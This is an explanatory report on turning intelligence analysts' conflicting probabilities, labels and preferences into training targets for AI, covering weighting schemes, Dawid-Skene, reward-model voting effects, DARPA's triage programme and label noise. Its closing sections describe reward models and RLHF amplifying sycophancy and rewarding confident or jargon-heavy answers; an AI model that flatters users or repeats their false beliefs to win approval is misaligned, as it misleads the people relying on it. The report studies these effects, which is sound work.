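The "surprisingly popular" rule also uses people's predictions of one another's answers, but it only selects an answer, so it can't determine whether the probability should be 75% or 90%.

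### Giving some analysts more weight

Instead of treating analysts equally, a developer can give more weight to those who do better on questions with known answers. The best-known version is the classical model devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which engineers and scientists have used to estimate risks such as volcanic eruptions. Experts give three numbers for each test quantity, for instance how many vehicles an inspected depot turned out to hold. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first number, a 50% chance that it lies below the second, and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. An expert's weight is then:

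weight = calibration score × information score

An expert whose calibration score falls below a chosen threshold gets no weight. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. On 20 questions, a perfect record has one true value below the expert's range, nine in each half of it and one above. An expert with two below and two above scores 0.62, while one with four below and four above scores 0.006. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

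If those two experts have equal information scores, the first gets about a hundred times the weight of the second. This weighting limits the influence of overconfident experts, but it can give one or two people nearly all the weight, so their random errors no longer average out. The weights are also reliable only to the extent that the test questions resemble the real ones. The scores don't measure access to information either, so the analyst with the best record may lack access to the compartment that contains the crucial intercept.

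Coherence offers a way to weight analysts without any known answers. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tried it on the 50 British analysts who had estimated which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They first corrected each analyst's four probabilities to total 100%, then weighted each analyst by how small that correction was:

weight = e^(−5*d*)

Here *d* is the straight-line distance between the original and corrected probabilities. If an analyst gives the three explanations of the valley site probabilities of 60%, 50% and 30%, her *d* is 0.23. She would get 32% of the weight of a colleague whose answers already added up to 100%.

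The researchers measured how far the answers were from the correct probabilities, in percentage points:

| Answers | Average error |
|---|---|
| Individual analysts, as given | 23 |
| Individual analysts, corrected to total 100% | 15 |
| Simple average of all 50, after correction | 9 |

The correction removed 35% of the error, and combining it with averaging removed 61%. The researchers drew 1,000 random groups of each size and found that most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few analysts. Adding a second analyst helped, and so did adding a third, but no single addition after that made a significant difference. An office with only three qualified people could therefore get most of the benefit.

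Weighting by coherence did slightly worse than the simple average, although it had improved accuracy in earlier research on general knowledge. The researchers suggest that the more coherent people in the earlier work may have known more facts, while here everyone had the same information. Intelligence work is often more like the earlier task, so the method may still be worth testing there.

The gains from correction and averaging are real but less impressive than they look. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by only 13.5 points on average, which is better than the typical analyst even after correction. When the researchers replaced the analysts' answers with random numbers, averaging reduced the error by a similar amount, because it pulls any set of answers towards the middle. Averaging the answers of more analysts also ranked the four tribes more accurately,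 while averaging more random numbers didn't, which is better evidence that the analysts knew something. The experiment had only one set of correct probabilities. Because all the analysts read the same file, it supports averaging as a way to reduce noise but can't test how to combine the answers of analysts who know different things.

### Discussion or a market

Analysts who can talk to each other may not need a formula for overlapping evidence. The two who each said 75% could compare notes, discover that one had an intercept and the other a photograph, and both move to 90%. The average of their new answers would then be correct, and extremising it would count the evidence twice. Satopää and his co-authors make the same point about the elite forecasters, whose team averages often needed little or no extremising because team members had already pooled what they knew.

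Ordinary discussion has well-known problems, such as junior people deferring to senior ones. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids some of them. Experts answer anonymously, a facilitator sends round a summary of the answers and often the reasons, and the experts answer again, usually for two or more rounds. The IDEA protocol has four steps, which give it its name:

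1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and answers privately.
2. Discuss: the experts see one another's answers, compare evidence and settle what the question means.
3. Estimate: each expert answers again in private.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second answers, usually by averaging them.

The protocol doesn't push the experts to agree, so any differences that remain after the discussion stay visible. It suits analysts who have interpreted the question differently. But its second step depends on sharing evidence, so only people with access to the same compartments can use it together.

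A prediction market can run even when participants are not allowed to share evidence. An analyst who has read the intercept can buy shares in "depot" until the price is close to 90%, without explaining why. Delphi can also run this way if the facilitator circulates only the numbers, but that risks double counting. Two analysts who both relied on the same message might each see the other's 75%, mistake it for independent support and move to 90%. Traders can make the same mistake. Both methods could also reveal that secret evidence exists, because anyone who sees a sudden jump in the price or average can infer that somebody has learned something.

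A market also needs many traders, and very few people may be cleared for a narrow question. Its shares can't pay out until the outcome is known, so a market on what is in the valley can't settle if nobody ever finds out. Delphi and IDEA can produce an answer without a known outcome.

The public comparisons of teams and markets used forecasters who were free to share what they knew. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes figures from Philip Tetlock in which markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of elite forecasters beat markets by 15% to 30%. The elite teams' lead over markets is partly due to who was on the teams. Some organisations mix the two approaches. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a British government website where civil servants, intelligence staff, diplomats and academics forecast anonymously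 and debate the questions.

### What the Good Judgment Project improved

Tetlock's figures come from the Good Judgment Project, which he led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The project won a forecasting competition that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, ran until 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a French troop withdrawal from Mali. The project randomly assigned some to a short course in probability and some to online teams. Each year it picked out the top 2% as "superforecasters" and had them work together. Chang and colleagues report that the course improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years.

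Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used a statistical model to work out why each change helped. The model measures bias, noise and how much information forecasters have. In one of their examples, a forecaster predicts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. If she learns the result of the first toss and answers 50% after heads and 0% after tails, her answers vary because she has information. If she bases the same answers on an unrelated toss, the variation is noise.

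The table shows their results for forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. The percentages are the model's estimates of how much each part reduced the first group's Brier score, so they don't add up exactly to the actual change.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
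| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 and 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction was the largest part of every improvement. This is surprising for the course, because it warned forecasters about biases such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the course taught people to turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. Teams also reduced bias, perhaps because the project told them to challenge one another. The superforecasters' results are weaker evidence about method, because the project selected them for their accuracy rather than at random.

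According to the model, removing all noise would cut a typical group's Brier score by about half, while removing bias or supplying the missing information would each cut it by about a quarter. If analysts' errors are made up of the same proportions of noise, bias and missing information, averaging even a few analysts' judgments should be worthwhile. Mandel and Tetlock complain that agencies almost entirely ignore noise and focus on correcting individual analysts, when they could also combine several analysts' judgments.

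Analysts' errors could have a quite different mix of causes, though. The volunteers worked from public information, whereas analysts separated by security compartments may lose more accuracy from missing information, which averaging doesn't supply. Analysts in one office may also share more bias.

The agencies made little use of the project's methods. They circulated its training course, but none of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include its kind of combined forecast in a finished report. The interviewees' most common explanations for why crowd forecasts were not widely adopted were bureaucratic politics (mentioned by 60%) and a lack of interest in numerical probabilities (56%).

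### Did volunteers beat analysts with secret information?

Press reports made the project famous for a stronger claim, that its best forecasters were 30% more accurate than people with classified information (Washington Times, 2014, citing NPR). If that were true of analysts in general, a developer might do better to collect labels from talented amateurs.

The public evidence is much narrower. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traced the claim to an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. That paper compared the project's forecasts with prices on the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market, using 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the market's 0.23.

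That best method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and extremised the result. A 2017 article by the project's own researchers attributes the result to superforecasters, but a representative of the project's commercial successor confirmed to the reviewers that the paper had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Goldstein's team picked the winning method after seeing the scores. This probably matters little, because several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

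Two other results from the same paper suggest that a large part of the difference comes from how the forecasts were combined. The project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when each group traded on its own prediction market, and the simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Nobody has published results from applying the project's best formula to the analysts' own probabilities, but technicalities and colleagues think that much of the gap might disappear.

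The market was also a poor way to collect what the analysts knew. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, said in a comment on the review that classified markets have to restrict who can take part and need algorithms to make up for the lack of trading. He also said that outsiders can't tell whether the participants were specialists on the questions they answered. For example, an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing at the price of the rouble. The volunteers also received small payments, which may have encouraged them to try harder.

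The choice of questions probably helped the volunteers too. According to Satopää and colleagues, IARPA wanted to measure general forecasting skill with as little influence from specialised knowledge as possible. An intercept or a recruited source is less likely to help with such questions than with one about what is inside four buildings in a closed valley.

The record also has gaps. The 30% figure first appeared in a newspaper column by David Ignatius in November 2013, six months before the end of the period that Goldstein's team studied, so the column must have relied on something other than that study. Ruhl says that someone leaked the figure, and much of the underlying information is still classified. Tetlock, as quoted by AI Impacts, was more careful than the headlines and said that the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts by 25% or 30%.

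The comparison is therefore good evidence that a well-designed method of combining many forecasts can beat a thinly traded market, even when the traders have access to secrets. Because the two groups' forecasts were combined differently, it is weak evidence that amateurs judge better than analysts.

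## How should conflicting labels and preferences be turned into a training target?

The formulas for combining probabilities need numbers, but many raters give only a yes or no, or a choice between two drafts. Developers who want a single training target from several raters' labels on the same case usually take a majority vote.

Voting works well when raters are about equally good and make independent errors. If three analysts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. It works badly when one analyst is much better than the rest. Suppose two analysts who are right 60% of the time say that the site in the valley is a depot, and a colleague who is right 90% of the time says it isn't. At even prior odds, the odds that it is a depot are:

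(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.25

The probability that "depot" is correct is therefore 20%, even though the majority voted for it. Over many cases, the majority of these three analysts would be right 79% of the time, and the best analyst alone would be right 90% of the time.

### Finding the better raters without an answer key

A developer may not know which analyst is the good one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised a way to estimate this for medical records, where observers make errors and the patient's true answer is unavailable. Applied to the valley and similar sites, it works like this:

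1. For each site, take the share of analysts who said "depot" as a first estimate of the probability that it is one.
2. Treat those estimates as correct, and work out how often each analyst says "depot" about depots and about other sites.
3. Use these error rates, and how common depots seem to be, to recalculate the probability for each site.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

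This can work without any known answers because accurate raters leave a pattern in the agreements. If the three analysts make independent errors, the two weaker ones agree with each other on 52% of sites, but each agrees with the strong one on 58%. Let an analyst's edge be twice her accuracy minus 1, so that it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If each analyst is equally accurate on depots and other sites, then for any two of them:

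share of agreements − share of disagreements = first edge × second edge

The right-hand side is 0.04 for the two weaker analysts and 0.16 for either of them paired with the strong one. The square of the strong analyst's edge is therefore 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so her edge is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%.

The developer needs many shared cases to do this. With only 100, chance typically moves each agreement rate by five points, almost as much as the difference between 52% and 58%.

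The method also handles an analyst who says yes too readily, because step 2 estimates her two error rates separately. Suppose she says "depot" for 95% of depots and 40% of other sites. Her "depot" should multiply the odds that a site is a depot by only about 2.4, while her "not a depot" should divide them by 12. A majority vote would count both answers equally.

### When raters share a source

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that the raters' errors on a site are independent. Suppose the two weaker analysts start relying on the same bad source. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they now agree on 90% of sites. The same calculation then estimates their accuracy at 95% and the strong analyst's at 59%. When they say "depot" and she disagrees, the method gives a probability above 99% that the site is a depot, although the correct probability is 15%.

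Knowing each rater's true accuracy would not fully resolve conflicting labels. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three raters in which a method that assumes independent errors is nearly certain of the wrong label, even though it uses the correct error rate for each rater. It also proves that adding more raters doesn't always remove such mistakes.

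*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors are among AI models that act as judges. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were scored against the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the Dawid-Skene method 70.7%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Analysts' errors could be more or less correlated than those of AI models.

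Newer methods try to allow for errors that judges share. *CARE* (2026) models hidden factors that sway all the judges, such as a preference for long answers. *JABER* (2026) tracks two possible explanations for agreement between judges, that the label is right or that the judges share a bias, and updates both as new judgments arrive. An intelligence office could also use provenance tags to show which labels depend on the same report, so that the developer can count those labels as one vote.

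A few cases with known answers also help. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that, with AI judges, calibrating every judge on a small set of checked labels usually works better than keeping only the most accurate judges. A less accurate analyst may likewise be worth keeping, especially if she makes different mistakes from the rest.

### How a reward model handles conflicting preferences

When analysts choose between drafts, the reward model usually uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives a draft that scores one point higher than another about a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the analysts' choices as likely as possible, by minimising the sum of −ln(*p*) over those choices, where *p* is the chance the formula gives to each one. The scores can match any split between two drafts, but with three drafts the same scores have to fit every pair, which is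 sometimes impossible.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters act on "hidden context", ordinary preference learning ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule. Hidden context is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as a rater's values, the instructions she received or an intercept she has read. An option's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another option.

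Suppose five analysts each compare every pair of three drafts about the valley. Three of the analysts have seen only the satellite images, and the other two have also read the intercept.

| Draft | Rank for the three who saw only images | Rank for the two who read the intercept | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An ammunition store" | 1st | 3rd | 6 |
| "Probably a missile depot" | 2nd | 1st | 7 |
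| "Certainly a missile depot" | 3rd | 2nd | 2 |

Three of the five analysts prefer "an ammunition store" to either of the other drafts. But "probably a missile depot" wins the most comparisons, because all five prefer it to "certainly a missile depot". The reward model's best-fitting scores are 1.55 for "probably a missile depot", 1.24 for "an ammunition store" and 0 for "certainly a missile depot". The model therefore predicts that 58% of analysts prefer "probably a missile depot" to "an ammunition store", when only 40% do.

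*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the general result. When the scores fit as well as possible, each draft's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. For "probably", the predictions are 58% against the store and 82% against "certainly", which average 70%, matching its seven wins in ten comparisons. A draft's predicted average rises with its score, so the draft with the highest actual average must have the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every draft. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, and the paper describes cases in which a model that isn't flexible enough ranks a draft above one that every rater preferred to it.

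### Small changes that reverse the result

The five analysts' preferences follow an example about favourite colours in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a small language model on 2,048 invented choices with this pattern, and it almost always gave the colour that corresponds to the "probably" draft. After they removed the third colour, which nobody had ranked first, the model switched to the majority's favourite. In the valley example, the developer could reverse the reward model's ranking of the two leading drafts just by leaving out the one that says "certainly".

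Adding near-copies also affects the result. If the AI system wrote a second, slightly reworded draft saying "certainly", then "probably" would easily beat both versions, and its lead over the store would grow from one win to three. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so a reward model's scores can depend on how many paraphrases are in the sample.

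The outcome can also change if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. The model then learns only that the store draft beat each of the others, and ranks it first. This is called the Copeland rule, and Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects process their data this way. The vote can therefore determine which analysts' view the model follows, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

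Analysts who understand the rule can exploit it. If two of the three who favour the store falsely said they preferred "certainly" to "probably", "probably" would win only five comparisons and the store would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport. An office in an intelligence agency might have reason to misreport if it wanted its view to prevail.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an AI adviser helps students apply to college. Most of the students are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students, so the adviser learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs. Analysts' choices could similarly teach a model to omit a warning that matters greatly to one commander. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit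 from comparisons alone. But they prove that ordinary preference learning ranks the options correctly when hidden context only adds similar random noise to every option, so carelessness among analysts does less harm than conflicting standards.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the single reward model as fitting a "mythical user" and calculates how badly this can serve real users. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and *β* measures how consistently people choose what they like more. When *β* is large, the standard method can produce only about 1/*β* of the best possible average satisfaction, or even less. A rule called maximal lotteries guarantees about 2/*β*, which is the most any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison. These are worst cases and don't show how much satisfaction a typical project loses.

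The maximal lotteries rule chooses a random mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. If one answer beats every other, the rule always picks it. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the rule gives each answer some chance of being picked. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a model this way on three colours in such a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas a model with standard training produced one arbitrary colour.

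This may be fair for colours, but a commander would not want the warning about the valley to depend on a random draw. In the example with five analysts, maximal lotteries would also choose "an ammunition store" every time, because the three analysts who haven't read the intercept are the majority. The Borda count happens to favour the better-informed analysts there, but neither rule uses information about what the analysts have read.

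### Training on the spread of answers

A developer can train the model to predict the whole distribution of analysts' answers instead of settling their disagreement. This keeps the minority's answer in the data, but the developer can't tell from the distribution whether the analysts split because some were careless or because two groups firmly disagreed.

A developer can also train a model to predict what each rater would say, which preserves who gave each answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested both approaches on four sets of text. The table compares the best result for each set with a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer or distribution. Lower scores are better, and the scales differ between rows.

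| Task | Raters | Error on the spread of answers: best and baseline | Error on individual answers: best and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.422 and 0.518 | 0.289 and 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.746 and 1.170 | 0.156 and 0.239 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.983 and 3.231 | 0.080 and 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.233 and 0.595 | 0.124 and 0.345 |

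The systems predicted individual raters' labels much better than the baseline did when the same four people had labelled the whole set. When hundreds of raters judged irony, even the best system was only slightly better than the baseline. A small office of analysts is more like the sets with four raters, but those raters had also explained each label in writing, and the leading systems used the explanations. Analysts' explanations might mention secret evidence, so a developer may not be able to use them.

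The three best systems overall predicted each rater's answer first, then combined the predictions into a distribution. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which showed a language model ten examples of a rater's earlier labels. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal and that details like age and gender made almost no difference. If this holds for analysts, a record of an analyst's past labels would be more useful than her job title. The competition didn't test predictions for new raters, so it is unclear how well a model would predict a new analyst's labels.

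Reward models can keep disagreement too. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to give each answer an average score *μ* and a spread *σ*. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then:

Φ((*μ*A − *μ*B) / √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. The researchers tested the method on chatbot conversations, where raters had judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop showed that the raters were using different standards, although the researchers had not given the model this information.

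The researchers then used the spread of scores to make the model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A version that judged each answer by the low end of its range of scores did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Learning the spread without using it this way didn't help. For analysts, a wide spread could flag drafts that need human review, but it wouldn't show which side was right.

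These methods work best if the developer keeps track of who made each choice. An even split between two drafts could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the analysts strongly prefer each one. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but that two can be enough under certain conditions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites another result in which people must rank at least three options. Each analyst should therefore judge several drafts, and the developer should store that analyst's answers together under a code.

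### Choosing whose judgment to follow

A developer might decide that some analysts deserve more influence. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates the options' scores and each rater's competence together, much as Dawid and Skene did for labels. This helps find raters who click at random. But it could also give a low competence score to an analyst who disagrees because she has read an intercept the others haven't, or because she minds false alarms less.

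Another approach is to keep several sets of values and choose between them openly. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of decisions about humanitarian aid, learns several expert profiles and weights them using observable facts. Its test used an invented population with known preferences. The approach needs those facts as input, and an agency might refuse to record some of them, such as which analysts have access to a compartment.

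### DARPA's In the Moment programme

The closest defence example is In the Moment, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in March 2022 to build AI for decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) compares these decisions to medical scans on which radiologists draw the edge of an organ differently. Researchers can judge a program by whether its line falls within the range of the experts' lines. In the Moment applies the same idea to triage, where medics decide whom to treat first.

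The programme divided the work into four parts. Some teams measured the attributes that guide experts' decisions, and others built AI systems that could match them. DARPA also paid for an independent evaluation and for advice on law, ethics and policy.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents an early dataset that links triage choices to attributes such as fairness and risk aversion. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. An ordinary model chooses to treat the thief first, but the same model chooses the other person when told to give weight to moral merit.

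Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the company's system for the programme. A language model scores each option on each attribute, and a separate statistical step uses the scores to choose an option. The system can adapt to a new medic from a few examples of that person's decisions, without treating anyone's choices as the correct ones.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results for 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers first measured four attributes: how much each person favoured patients who weren't to blame for the situation, favoured their own unit, protected their own safety, and searched for more casualties instead of treating those already found. They then showed each person the decisions of a system that closely matched their attributes,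 one that matched them poorly, and an untuned one. The participants rated how much they trusted each system and chose which one they would let decide for them.

Participants tended to trust a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several attributes combined, so alignment explained about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned system and the untuned one, they chose the aligned system 85% of the time.

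Both results can be true. Some people are more trusting of machines in general, which makes ratings vary more but matters less when one person compares two systems. A forced choice also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. The 85% therefore shows that people usually preferred the aligned system to the untuned one, but not that they trusted it enough to use it on real patients.

British and American researchers ran a similar trial in the UK in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants learned only after the exercise that the "medic" whose decisions they were reviewing was an AI. The announcement includes no figures.

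### Why trust is not accuracy

Trust may be a reasonable thing to measure in triage cases with no agreed answer, but even there it reflects only the views of the person who delegates. A medic who favours his own unit may trust a system that does the same, while a wounded soldier from another unit would have good reason to object.

The question about the valley has a correct answer. If an analyst wrongly believes that the site is an ammunition store, she will probably find a system that shares her mistake more convincing than one that corrects it. Rewarding the system for winning her trust would train it to repeat her errors. Kitware reports that the programme's next phase covers cybersecurity, and that DARPA aims to raise the share of decisions people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. That share measures people's willingness to rely on the system, so the quality of the decisions needs a separate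 test.

The programme's method suits differences in values better than disputes about facts. A developer could train one model to estimate the probability that a site is a depot, and adjust only the warning threshold to suit each commander. Every commander would then see the same probability, even if some were warned at a lower probability than others.

### Recording dissents

Intelligence agencies already record disagreement in US National Intelligence Estimates, where an agency that rejects a judgment can have its dissent and reasons printed under its own name. In the 2002 dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, a training target based on the distribution of the six agencies' answers would have given the correct answer a third of the weight. It would have omitted the fact that one of the two dissenters was the Energy Department, which had nuclear expertise.

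A recorded dissent shows who disagreed and why, which a distribution leaves out. But readers can ignore it, as officials did with the dispute over the tubes. It also rarely gives a probability, and agencies may leave out minor disagreements to reach a joint text.

A training record could combine the two approaches by storing every analyst's probability and any dissent, with the reasons for it. Developers could then train a report-writing model to state the main judgment and the strongest objection to it. Reviewers would need to check that the model wasn't inventing objections just because most of its training examples included them.

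### Matching the target to the disagreement

The table matches a training target to each cause of disagreement. Its recommendations are inferences, because studies tested these methods with medics, online raters or AI models rather than intelligence analysts.

| Cause of disagreement | Suitable target | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Majority vote if raters are equally good, Dawid-Skene if they aren't | Shared errors look like reliability |
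| Different information | A new judgment after they share evidence, or a pooled probability that allows for overlap | Analysts who lack the crucial report outvote the one who has it |
| Different readings of the question | New answers to a clearer question | The model learns a mixture of answers to two questions |
| Different thresholds | A shared probability, with a separate threshold for each user | A yes-or-no label hides the choice of threshold |
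| Different values or standards | Separate profiles, or one openly chosen standard | A single reward model makes the choice without anyone noticing |

The last row applies to disputes like the one between the psychiatrists and to most preferences between two sound drafts. Someone in authority has to decide which standard the model should follow, because no formula can determine that from the votes.

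A developer often won't know the cause of a disagreement when the labels arrive, and one dataset may contain all five causes. She should therefore store each analyst's original answer, with a code for the analyst and a record of the evidence, even if she trains the first model on a majority vote. She would need the individual answers to calculate a different target later, and she can't recover them from the majority label.

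## Does a model trained on such feedback copy its errors or get past them?

Any target a developer chooses will contain errors, and whether the model repeats them depends mainly on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose 80% of well-informed raters prefer report A to report B, but misclicks and mix-ups between the two reports flip a quarter of the labels at random. Then 65% of the labels favour A (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25), and a reward model trained on enough of them still ranks A first.

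Suppose 30% of raters always choose whichever report sounds more confident. The other 70% weigh the evidence, and 60% of them prefer a cautious report on the valley to a confident one. The cautious report then gets 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%, of the labels, so the model learns to prefer the confident one. Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters makes that result more certain.

If *p* is the share of informed raters who prefer a report and *ε* is the share of labels flipped at random, the report's share of the labels is

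0.5 + (1 − 2*ε*)(*p* − 0.5)

This stays on the same side of 50% as *p* whenever fewer than half the labels flip. But random errors mean the developer needs more labels. In the first example, it needs nearly six times as many to be equally sure that A is ahead, and a small office may not be able to supply them.

If a share *s* of raters always choose the confident report, the cautious one gets (1 − *s*)*p* of the votes. It loses its majority once *s* exceeds 1 − 1/(2*p*). If *p* is 60%, that threshold is only one rater in six.

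### How training enlarges a small preference

A model trained to earn high rewards doesn't simply reproduce the raters' split. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard method, in which each answer's new chance is proportional to its old chance times e^(*βr*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

The table applies their formula to the two examples, assuming that the model was equally likely to write either report before training and that *β* is 5.

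| Labels | Share favouring the report that informed raters prefer | Its lead in reward | Chance that the trained model writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A, no errors | 80% | 1.39 | 99.9% |
| Report A, a quarter flipped | 65% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Cautious report, no errors | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| Cautious report, three in ten always choose the confident one | 42% | −0.32 | 17% |

Training almost cancels the effect of the random errors because it enlarges whatever lead is left. It also enlarges the one-sided error, so a report that 42% of raters chose appears only 17% of the time.

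Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They wrote prompts containing a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers got the higher average reward. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

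They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake in it. Nobody has tested this on analysts, but if it is true of them, the analyst who believes the site is an ammunition store should not be the only one to rate the AI's answers to her questions.

### Experiments with bad labels

The experiments on this question used labels from online raters, public datasets or other AI models. None used labels from intelligence analysts, so applying any of their results to analysts' feedback is an extrapolation.

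Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of two sizes on a public set of preferences after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the damage. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

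Which labels were wrong mattered a great deal. Reward models kept most of what they had learned when Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners, but lost nearly all of it when the swapped pairs were the 30% that were the closest calls. Wu argues that close calls drive a disproportionate share of a reward model's learning. In controlled tests, the method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reversed up to 85% of the most clear-cut wrong choices, and almost all its reversals were correct, but no method could undo errors on close calls. This is discouraging for analysts' preferences, since two competent drafts about the same site will often be close in quality.

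Asking raters for reasons may not reveal the bad labels either. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and then explain their choices, but on some trials showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and many gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. Analysts who know the subject might notice more often.

Some consistent errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on a seven-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Shifting every label by one step produced scores between 0.808 and 0.846 on a standard test, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. The shift had little effect because the training method also learns where the boundaries between the steps lie. If a developer uses such a method, an office whose analysts all mark one step too harshly may do little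 damage. The raters who always choose the confident report are more dangerous because their error depends on a feature of the text, its confidence, that the reward model can learn to reward.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if raters share a bias because they work under the same conditions, as analysts in one office do, a reward model will probably learn it.

### Reward models and cautious writing

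A reward model can also turn raters' slight preference into a strong one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined the training data for four widely used reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in jargon or mainly in vagueness, and asked people to judge them. For both kinds of pair, the reward models picked a different answer from the human majority more than half the time.

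*One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), has the finding closest to the example of the cautious report. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers from tests of knowledge and mathematics, then scored them with five reward models, most of them among the best available. All five gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the right answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

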